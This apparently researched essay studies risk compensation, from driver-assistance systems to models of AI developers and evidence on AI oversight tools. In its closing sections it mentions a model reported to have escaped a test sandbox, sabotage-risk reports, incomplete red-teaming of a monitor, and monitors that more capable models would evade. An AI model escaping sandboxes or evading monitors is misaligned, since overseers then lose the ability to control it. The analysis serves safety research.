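If drivers respond mainly to devices they can feel working, three systems that followed ABS should have had very different results. Electronic stability control often acts without the driver noticing. Automatic emergency braking is easy to notice when it acts, but most drivers seldom need it. Partial automation steers, brakes and accelerates for long stretches while the driver must keep watching the road, so its help is obvious throughout.

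### Electronic stability control

According to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, stability control compares the driver's steering with the car's actual course. If the two differ because the car has begun to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring the car back on course. The American road safety agency has required stability control on new cars and light trucks since 2011. Webb assessed the results for the agency in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025).

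Webb compared versions of 122 models from just before and just after their makers went from not offering stability control to fitting it on every car. Buyers of these models could not choose the system as an extra, so the comparison is less distorted by cautious people's tendency to buy safety equipment. Among vehicles in police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, those with stability control were 47.7% less likely (95% confidence interval 16% to 67%) to have simply rolled over without hitting another vehicle.

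This comparison is poor at detecting offsetting behaviour, because it measures rollovers as a share of all crashes. If drivers with stability control took more risks and had more crashes of other kinds, the share of rollovers would fall and the system would look better than it was. Webb also held travel speed constant, although driving faster is the most likely response. Before any adjustment, rollovers were 58% less common with stability control. If drivers with the system had been going faster, allowing for speed should have increased its estimated benefit, but the benefit shrank. This suggests they were not going faster, but only weakly, because half the vehicles had no recorded speed.

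SWOV reports a similar effect across 15 international studies, in which stability control cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 30 to 50% in ordinary cars. The American reductions are smaller across crashes of every type, at about 6% for police-reported crashes and 18% for fatal ones.

These figures may be too high. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) write in *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* that earlier researchers measured the system's effect on very specific types of crash, and did not allow for differences between people who bought it and people who did not, or for changes in how people drove with it. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (2024), they suggest that drivers may adapt over long periods. The objection about buyers applies less to Webb, who left out cars with optional stability control. The objection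 about slow adaptation is harder to answer. In one survey of 2,000 drivers, people reported driving less carefully when they believed they had the system, so a driver who never feels it act may still respond to having read about it.

Some of the benefit goes to people in other cars. Berlemann and Matthes (2013), in *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems*, studied two-vehicle crashes in Germany and found that ABS and stability control in one car reduced the harm even when the other driver caused the crash.

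### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead with radar, a camera or both, and applies the brakes if a collision seems imminent. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's page *Advanced driver assistance*, carmakers that had signed a voluntary agreement were fitting it to at least 95% of their light vehicles by 2026.

The largest evaluations come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American road safety agency. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. The researchers compared how often cars with and without automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead, relative to how often they were themselves hit from behind, to adjust for how much people drove. After further adjustments for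 the driver, the car and the road, they estimated that automatic braking prevented 49% of crashes into the vehicle ahead.

A follow-up by PARTS, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found that rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries fell 55% and those with serious or fatal injuries fell 42%.

The method assumes that automatic braking does not affect how often a car is hit from behind. Evans's results for ABS give some reason to doubt this, since a car that stops sooner may surprise the driver following it. If cars with automatic braking were hit 10% more often, the true reduction would be 44%. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) avoided this problem by counting crashes per mile driven, and found that Nissan Rogues with automatic braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on freeways than Rogues without it.

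No one has a reliable figure for the engineering effect of automatic braking, but we can put a limit on the offset share. A perfect system would prevent 100% of rear-end crashes, and the observed fall was 49%, so the offset share for these crashes can't be above 0.51. For drivers to have cancelled half of the benefit, the system would have to be able to prevent 98% of these crashes. It falls well short of that because it has trouble at high speeds and with motorcycles and trucks. If it could have prevented 70%, the offset share would be 0.3.

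Drivers could still have become less careful in ways that lead to other crashes. Pedestrian crashes don't clearly show whether this happened, because many of these cars also brake automatically for pedestrians. PARTS found that this feature cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by about 9%. The gain could be small because less careful driving offset some of the benefit, or because the system often fails to detect people in time.

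The gains from automatic braking have lasted. Cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years had 46% fewer rear-end crashes in data that run to 2023, when many owners had been driving with the system for years. The reduction was 52% for newer models, most likely because the technology had improved.

Stability control plausibly kept its benefits because drivers rarely feel it act. This explanation is less plausible for automatic braking, because every car with it in the PARTS data also had a forward collision warning, which regularly reminded drivers that the car was monitoring the road. A better explanation may be that drivers gain little by relying on automatic braking. It does none of the ordinary work of driving, and a driver who leaves the braking to the car must put up with an alarm and a violent stop.

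### Partial automation and crashes

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front, with lane centering, which steers continuously. More than half of new vehicle lines in the United States offered it in 2023. Drivers using adaptive cruise control tend to leave longer gaps and brake less harshly, which was some reason to expect partial automation to make driving safer.

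Cicchino tested whether partial automation has a benefit beyond that of automatic braking and of lane-keeping systems, which steer only when a car starts to leave its lane. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer crashes on freeways than Rogues with only the simpler systems, which at first suggested that it does. Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers would seldom use ProPILOT Assist.

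| Nissan Rogues with partial automation, compared with simpler systems alone | Freeways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Crashes after leaving the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The difference was at least as large where partial automation was mostly switched off, so something else must explain much of it, such as better headlights or more careful owners. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane keeping alone, but this was not statistically significant. Earlier insurance studies of the same cars found no reduction in claims from adding partial automation. In IIHS (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

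These results don't show that partial automation is dangerous, or that drivers cancelled out a safety benefit. The cars had early versions of the technology. Only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were of a relevant type and happened on interstate highways, so a driver who used the system half the time on those roads could avoid at most 3% of crashes, even if it worked perfectly. There is also no good estimate of how many crashes the system would prevent if drivers didn't change their behavior, so the share of that benefit lost to riskier driving can't be calculated.

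### Drivers who get used to it

Studies of driver attention show a clearer change than crash records do. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvos with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, to 29 people near Boston for four weeks and filmed them driving. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of freeway driving time they spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as phones, food and grooming.

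| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the updates | 12% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| B, after one update | 13% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| C, after both updates | 15% | 32% | 19% | 34% |

At first, Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but they then became much less careful. Group C was highly distracted from the start when using it. Group C had a more capable system, spent more time on freeways, and received training that emphasised the benefits of automation, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Any of these differences could explain why Group C relaxed sooner.

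The figures for weeks 3 and 4 are based on little driving. Group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in those weeks and group B for only 36 minutes, so one driver's long distraction could have changed the result. Group C's eight hours of data are more reliable, but they show high distraction throughout rather than a gradual increase. Results also differ between studies. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by McDonnell and others in which drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, even after six weeks of practice.

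Drivers can be more distracted without being in more danger, because the car can correct some of their lapses. In the first two weeks, group C was distracted about twice as much with Pilot Assist as without it. If the system halved the danger of each distracted minute and did not change the danger of attentive ones, these drivers would have been about as safe with it as without it. Nobody has measured how much protection it gives.

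### What attention monitoring changed

Carmakers try to limit distraction by monitoring the driver. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car measured the turning force on the wheel to infer whether the driver's hands were on it. If it detected no force for too long, it flashed a visual alert, then added sounds. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

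Between the first and fourth weeks, the number of brief visual alerts per mile rose by 26%, while the number that escalated further fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before an alert escalated. Around brief alerts, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

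The alerts seem to have shortened the longest lapses without making drivers more attentive overall. Mueller and colleagues' estimates imply that a typical driver spent about 16 minutes under alert per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. These figures are only a rough guide to inattention, because the researchers analysed the video around alerts and not whole trips. They also had no comparison group, and drivers without monitoring might have become much more distracted.

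The threat of losing Autopilot may have worked better. The system locked drivers out nine times in the first week and once in the fourth. However, one driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16 lockouts.

Part of the trouble was that the car monitored movement of the steering wheel rather than the driver's attention. In about half of the brief alerts for which the video was clear enough, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it. Other drivers silenced the alert with a knee. Harkey says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. Only one of 14 partial automation systems earned an acceptable rating when the institute first rated their safeguards, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation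 Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024).

Another approach is to keep the driver involved. Some systems stay on when the driver steers, while others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free in situations that most people would find worrying. The owners were predicting their own behavior, and buyers of different makes may differ in other ways.

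### How well the four conditions fit

The table checks the three systems against Hedlund's four conditions for offsetting behaviour.

| Condition | Stability control | Automatic emergency braking | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers notice it | Rarely | Occasionally | All the time |
| It makes driving easier or feel safer | Only for those who know about it | Somewhat | Yes |
| They have a motive to change | Faster driving on bends | A glance at the phone | Phone, food or rest |
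| They are free to change | Yes | Yes | Yes, between alerts |
| Result | Far fewer rollovers | Half as many rear-end crashes | More distraction, no clear change in crashes |

The conditions work reasonably well for stability control, which most drivers don't notice, and for partial automation, which meets all four. They work less well for automatic braking. Drivers know they have it, may feel safer because of it, and could use their phones more in slow traffic, yet it prevents about half of the crashes it targets. The conditions cover whether a motive exists but not how strong it is, which seems to matter more. A driver with partial automation gains a free hand for an hour, while one who relies on automatic braking gains a few seconds at the risk of an emergency stop.

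Although drivers can feel ABS working, offsetting behaviour probably explained only a minor part of its disappointing results among ordinary motorists. Stability control may have done better mainly because it corrects skids that ABS leaves to the driver.

### Chosen risk and drifting attention

The conditions also assume that people decide how to respond. A driver who switches on Pilot Assist and picks up a sandwich has made a choice, much like Peltzman's driver who speeds up in a safer car. Another driver may intend to watch the road but start daydreaming after the car has needed no help for twenty minutes. That driver has not chosen more risk and gets nothing in return, but may react just as late when the car makes a mistake.

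Much of the behaviour in these studies, such as eating or answering a phone, looks deliberate, and Autopilot users timed their lapses to avoid the harsher alerts. Some drivers also based their choices on a mistaken belief about what their cars could do. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) reports that 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although none of these cars can drive itself without supervision.

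The studies probably underestimate how much drivers' minds wander, because cameras can't record that as they can phone use. Reagan and colleagues suggest that drivers grow complacent as they come to trust the system. That complacency could lead them to decide that texting is safe, or simply to stop noticing what the traffic is doing.

Researchers could distinguish drifting attention from deliberate risk-taking by looking at when lapses happen. Drifting should get worse the longer a quiet stretch of road continues, and should stop when traffic becomes demanding. A driver who is choosing to take risks might pick up the phone as soon as the system is on, and should respond to penalties such as losing the system for the rest of the trip. Penalties would do less for a driver who doesn't realise their attention has drifted. That driver needs something to do, such as part of the steering.

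## Models of AI developers who respond to better safety tools

A company deciding how capable an AI system to release is more like a mine owner than an inattentive driver, because it chooses how much risk to take and profits from taking more. There is no long record of AI catastrophes to study, so economists have used models to work out when such a company would offset a safety gain by taking more risk and when it would keep the gain.

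### A single developer

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, describes the simplest case. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely the company deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe or does not, and the chance that it does not is

survival = exp(−*C*/*S*)

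where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Survival is certain if *C* is zero. It falls as *C* rises, but more slowly when *S* is large.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and any other outcome is worth *C* + *k*. The constant *k* is therefore the value the developer puts on a world without the new system, compared with a catastrophe. It is positive for anyone who would rather go without AI than be killed by it. The developer's expected payoff is

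exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

Each small increase in *C* makes success more valuable, which adds exp(−*C*/*S*) per unit. It also makes success less likely, which subtracts exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)/*S*. The developer stops when the two are equal, which happens when (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 1. This gives

*C* = *S* − *k*

survival = exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*))

If *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer releases nothing.

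Suppose *k* is 1 and safety researchers double *S* from 2 to 4. The developer responds by raising *C* from 1 to 3, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 39% to 53%. If the developer had left *C* at 1, the risk would have fallen to 22%. The offset share is therefore about 1.8.

A sensible developer would more than use up the gain in safety because it compares proportions. Doubling *S* halves the proportional loss of survival from each extra unit of capability, so the developer keeps adding capability until the proportional gain from another unit has also halved. This happens when *C* + *k* doubles from 2 to 4. Since *k* is fixed, *C* must triple, from 1 to 3. Danger depends on *C*/*S*, which therefore rises by half.

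If *k* were 0, *C* would only double, and survival would stay at 37% no matter how much safety work anyone did. In this model, safety work raises survival only if *k* is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

The expected payoff of the developer with a *k* of 1 has risen from 1.2 to 1.9, so it is better off by its own standards, but anyone who shares the danger and not the benefits is worse off.

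### Whether the developer is holding back

So far the developer could always gain by making *C* larger. Now suppose 1 is the most it could usefully build or sell, even if there were no danger.

| Safety work *S* | *C* without a cap | Survival | *C* capped at 1 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

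With the cap, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 raises survival from 61% to 78%, and the offset share is zero. The developer has the same preferences as before, but the cap now limits it, rather than its own concern for safety, so extra safety does not make it less cautious.

The capped column also falls before it rises. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements got people flying, and later ones made each flight safer without tempting pilots to do much they weren't already doing. Heroin may still be at the start of this pattern. Far fewer people use it than drink alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous. If it were as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular than alcohol and kill more people than either does now.

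The same reasoning would explain why racing drivers seem to offset more of the benefit of safety devices than most commuters, who already drive nearly as fast as they want to.

A sharp cap is unrealistic, as Trammell acknowledges. The last bit of useful capability is usually worth little, so a developer close to its limit would still hold back slightly and would respond slightly to better safety. The model also leaves out the developer's own safety work. The developer might cut that work when outsiders do more, which would also lose the benefit. But building a more capable system takes time, and everyone is safer until the developer has done so.

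### How much restraint there is to lose

A reader of Trammell's post raised the strongest objection to it, which is that AI developers were not holding back much in 2024 and might never do so. If they are already going about as fast as they can, they are in the capped column, and safety work reduces risk without leading them to go faster. The reader added that a lot of technical safety work helps people agree on how dangerous AI systems are, which matters because the developer most likely to press ahead is the one who sees the least danger.

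Trammell accepted most of this and edited the post to say it was not obvious whether the effect was important for AI. He guessed that there was little restraint at the time but thought it could well increase. A developer whose system might bring enormous benefits or a catastrophe would have a strong reason to be very cautious, and a new safety tool could reduce that caution.

The two disagree mainly about the future, and some evidence about it is now available. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. These statements are weak evidence of restraint, because a company can support a general slowdown and still develop AI at full speed until one begins.

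The model can also show the effect of better information. Suppose *S* is really 2 but the developer believes it is 4. The developer then chooses a *C* of 3, and survival is exp(−3/2), or 22%. If a test reveals the true figure, the developer cuts *C* to 1, which raises survival to 61%. The test does not make any system safer at a given level of capability, so it creates no safety gain for the developer to offset by raising *C*.

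Tests help in this way only when the developer is overconfident. A developer that wrongly believed *S* was 1 would have released nothing, and the same test would lower survival from 100% to 61%. An AI oversight tool can also both inform and protect. A monitor that blocks harmful actions also shows how often the system attempts them, and the two effects may push the developer in opposite directions.

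### The shape of the danger

The result also depends on the formula for survival, exp(−*C*/*S*), in which danger depends only on the ratio of capability to safety work. Doubling *S* therefore lets the developer double *C* at no extra risk, however capable the system already is. Trammell compares this to a fall in the price of capability, which would naturally lead a developer to buy more.

Some other survival formulas based on a ratio give similar results. If survival is 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* is 0, the developer chooses *C* = √(*S*/3), and survival is 67% whatever *S* is. Trammell expects the results to hold for *S*/(*C* + *S*) as well, but with that formula the developer would always want to raise *C* further. With *k* at 1 and *S* at 2, the developer's expected payoff is 2(*C* + 1)/(*C* + 2), which keeps rising towards 2 as *C* grows, while survival falls towards zero.

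Safety work could instead help only with modest systems. Suppose survival is exp(−*C*/*S*) for *C* up to 1, as before, but each unit of capability beyond 1 stays as dangerous as it was when *S* was 2:

survival = exp(−1/*S* − (*C* − 1)/2) for *C* above 1

When *k* is 1 and *S* is 2, this is the original model, so the developer chooses a *C* of 1 and survival is 61%. When *S* doubles to 4, a system with a *C* of 1 becomes safer, but raising *C* further is no more attractive than before. The developer therefore keeps *C* at 1, and survival rises to 78%.

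That is the same gain as with the cap, even though this developer is holding back out of caution. Restraint is therefore necessary for an offset but not sufficient. An offset also depends on whether the safety work makes the next, more dangerous step safer. Trammell accordingly recommends, other things being equal, work that protects the system a company was going to release anyway. One example might be a monitor that catches today's systems but that a more capable one would evade, provided the developer knows where the monitor stops working.

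Nobody knows which formula best fits AI, or whether one formula could cover every kind of tool. The offset share of 1.8 therefore illustrates what can happen and is not a forecast.

### When rivals compete the gain away

The developer in Trammell's model has no competitors. In practice, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

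Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether a breakthrough in AI safety always leads to safer systems. In their model, each company can gain performance by accepting less safety. A safety breakthrough lets a company become safer at the same performance, or raise performance to beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, explains that competition can eliminate the entire safety benefit.

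A small example shows how. Two companies compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. A catastrophe costs each of them 1, and survival is exp(−*C*/*S*) with *C* now the combined total. Each company's expected payoff is then

survival × (chance of winning + 1) − 1

If both companies have capability *c*, each has an even chance of winning. A small increase in one company's capability raises its chance of winning by 1/(4*c*) per unit and cuts the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S* per unit. The company has no reason to change its capability when 1/(4*c*) = 1.5/*S*, so both choose *c* = *S*/6. The table adds a version in which neither company's capability can exceed 1.5.

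| Safety work *S* | Each company's capability | Survival | Capability with a limit of 1.5 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 72% | 1 | 72% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 72% | 1.5 | 72% |
| 12 | 2 | 72% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 24 | 4 | 72% | 1.5 | 88% |

Without a limit, the companies' added risk cancels the entire safety gain. Unlike the lone developer, they get nothing from taking that risk, because each still has an even chance of the same prize in an equally dangerous world. When *S* rose from 6 to 12, both would have been better off if they had agreed to stay where they were, which would have put survival at 85%.

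Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit a performance boundary, the point at which further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary can't use a safety insight to gain performance, so it makes them safer. Companies below it may use all of a small insight to gain performance, as they do here when *S* goes from 6 to 9, and only a larger one makes anyone safer. Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies care least about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety insight also helps researchers push the boundary outwards, which would undo some of the safety gain.

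Insights that do not scale with performance reduce risk in this model, as in the example of a tool that protects only modest systems. Improving the safety of the leading company alone can also reduce risk, as can helping the laggard once the leader has reached the boundary.

The two models differ on whether safety work could increase the danger. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice, since it requires an insight that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Trammell thinks it is typical when *k* is positive and the developer is far from its limit. They may disagree partly because their models reward capability differently. Trammell's developer gains from every extra unit of capability, whereas the companies in the example above gain only by getting ahead of each other, and neither gets ahead.

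### Cheaper computing and faster safety research

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let companies divide their computing power between performance and safety, and ask what happens when it gets cheaper. Performance grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to a power *β*. Safety grows in the same way with a power *α*, but gets harder as performance rises, at a rate *θ*. If a company doubles its computing power for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

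2^(*α* − *θβ*)

With *α* and *β* at 0.5, the odds fall by 16% when *θ* is 1.5 and rise by 19% when *θ* is 0.5. When identical companies compete, cheaper computing makes them less safe if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and safer if it is smaller. A large enough subsidy to one company can make disaster very unlikely, because that company can win easily and spend the rest on safety, but a small subsidy may just intensify the race. These results come from solving the model numerically for chosen values, and nobody has measured *θ* for real AI systems.

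*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. A summary of the paper, *information in risky technology races*, cautions against relying too heavily on any single model, including the one in the paper.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result by modelling danger differently. In their model, safety research raises a capability threshold at a steady rate. Two companies face no risk of disaster while both their systems stay at or below the threshold, but they share a risk as soon as either system exceeds it. The companies can therefore make their systems more capable without adding danger if they advance in step with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

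Suppose the companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both went at top speed, and that the risk above the threshold is constant. If safety research moves at a fifth of their top speed, both do better by pacing than by racing forever when the risk is at least 8% a year. If it moves at three-fifths of their top speed, a risk of 4% is enough. Faster safety research favours restraint because waiting for it sacrifices less profit. It doesn't ensure restraint, because at intermediate levels of risk each company will still race if it expects the other to.

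Competition may itself determine how much restraint AI developers show. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, once enough companies are in a race, they keep going even if they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

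In the same model, if a company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too. Gan (2026), however, finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that rivals slow only part of the way and that a common rule achieves much more. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race.

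### An AI race played for small stakes

All these models assume that companies respond sensibly to incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved when paired online, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

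The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and this was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
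| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. The rules help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who also chose Safe for nine rounds would tie and earn 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once would win the race and raise expected earnings to about 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90%.

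The comparison between the 60% and 10% groups comes closest here to testing for offsetting behaviour, because it shows how people play when the same race becomes much safer. Using the average shares of Unsafe choices, a winner's risk of a setback falls from about 33% to 6.4%. It would have fallen to 5.6% if people had played the same way in both groups, so the offset share is about 0.03. But under this design the players, like companies near a performance boundary, could not have offset much of the gain in safety. Even if everyone in the safer group had chosen Unsafe every time, their risk would have been only 10% and the offset share about 0.16.

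Even that small response is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. About two-thirds of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant after allowing for nationality and other characteristics.

The clearest pattern was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had just done so. The paper's title comes from the idea that falling behind drives people to take risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, the player who was behind was somewhat more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those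 who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe next. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The experiment cannot show that competition made people less safe, because every player had a rival. A setback also affected only the winner, whereas in the models of competing companies one firm's gamble endangers all of them. The players were members of the public with a few pounds at stake, and none received a new safety tool partway through a race, so the experiment did not test how they would respond to one.

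## Evidence on AI oversight tools and riskier use

Since 2025, companies that build and use AI have adopted several new safety tools, including monitors that block an AI system's actions, requirements that a person approve an action, and tests before release. To show that people offset the benefit of such a tool, a researcher would need to know how much the tool would reduce risk if people's behavior stayed the same, how much more access or how much harder work people give the AI once the tool is in place, and how much of that increase would have happened anyway.

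The last of these is the hardest to find out. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running software, keep getting more capable, so companies would be giving them more to do even without better monitors, much as mine owners would have dug more coal even without the safety lamp. No study seems to have measured an offset share for any AI oversight tool. The evidence consists of company policies, usage data and incident reports, and most of it comes from Anthropic and concerns the Claude models that the company sells.

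### Release on condition of safeguards

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, requires a model that reaches its "High" level of capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys it.

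These rules permit a release only once the safeguards exist. A better safeguard therefore lets the company release a more capable model than it otherwise could, which is a planned exchange of safety for capability. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the tests it had run on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to meet its policy's commitments. It released Opus 4, the more capable of the two, under stricter protections than Sonnet 4.

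The exchange may use up only part of the safety gain, or more than all of it. Suppose a framework allows at most a 1% chance of a serious accident, and the company's current model carries a risk of 0.8%. A new monitor halves this to 0.4%. If the next model is more capable and raises the risk to 0.6%, the offset share is 0.5. If it instead raises the risk to the 1% limit, the offset share is 1.5, and the risk is higher than before the monitor was added.

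A limit like this differs from Wilde's target level of risk because a company below the limit has no need to take more risk. It also rules out any risk above 1%, whereas no rule capped the risk to miners at Wallsend. But the limit works only if somebody can measure the risk, and neither company's condition gives a number.

The company must also know whether its safeguards work. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers a model called Claude Mythos Preview, three days after it came out. The red-teaming, or deliberate attack in search of weaknesses, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

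Mythos Preview is also an example of a better-behaved model that may be more dangerous. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Six months later Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" but added that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people have more reason to trust it with difficult work.

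Buddle made a similar point about the safety lamp and the pits it made workable. But Anthropic would presumably have made its models more capable whether or not they behaved better. The added danger results from offsetting behaviour only if Anthropic released the model sooner, or gave it more access, because it behaved better.

### What users approve as they gain experience

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes unless they told it not to. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) compared new users with experienced ones. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

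| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approve everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which they interrupt the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical and emphasises that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

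Whether experienced users supervise more closely than beginners depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per minute of work. If experienced users set tasks that take twice as long, their 9 interruptions per 100 turns are equivalent to 4.5 per 100 of a beginner's turns, slightly fewer than beginners make. The longest turns did grow between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

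The comparison may also mislead because people who had trouble with the agent could have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group. In any case, these users were mostly responding to their experience with the agent, not to a new oversight tool. Being able to interrupt the agent may have made them more willing to let it run, but the data cannot separate this effect from growing trust in Claude, which was also improving.

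Approval prompts gave little protection even to users who kept them on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they evidently read some requests more closely than others.

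Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% among those who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The decline looks more like the drifting attention of drivers using partial automation than a decision to take risks. However, the testers were working on somebody else's code and might have been more careful with their own.

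Other users did decide to give up a safeguard, because it was tiresome, before a better one was available. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and their share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

### A monitor in place of the approval prompt

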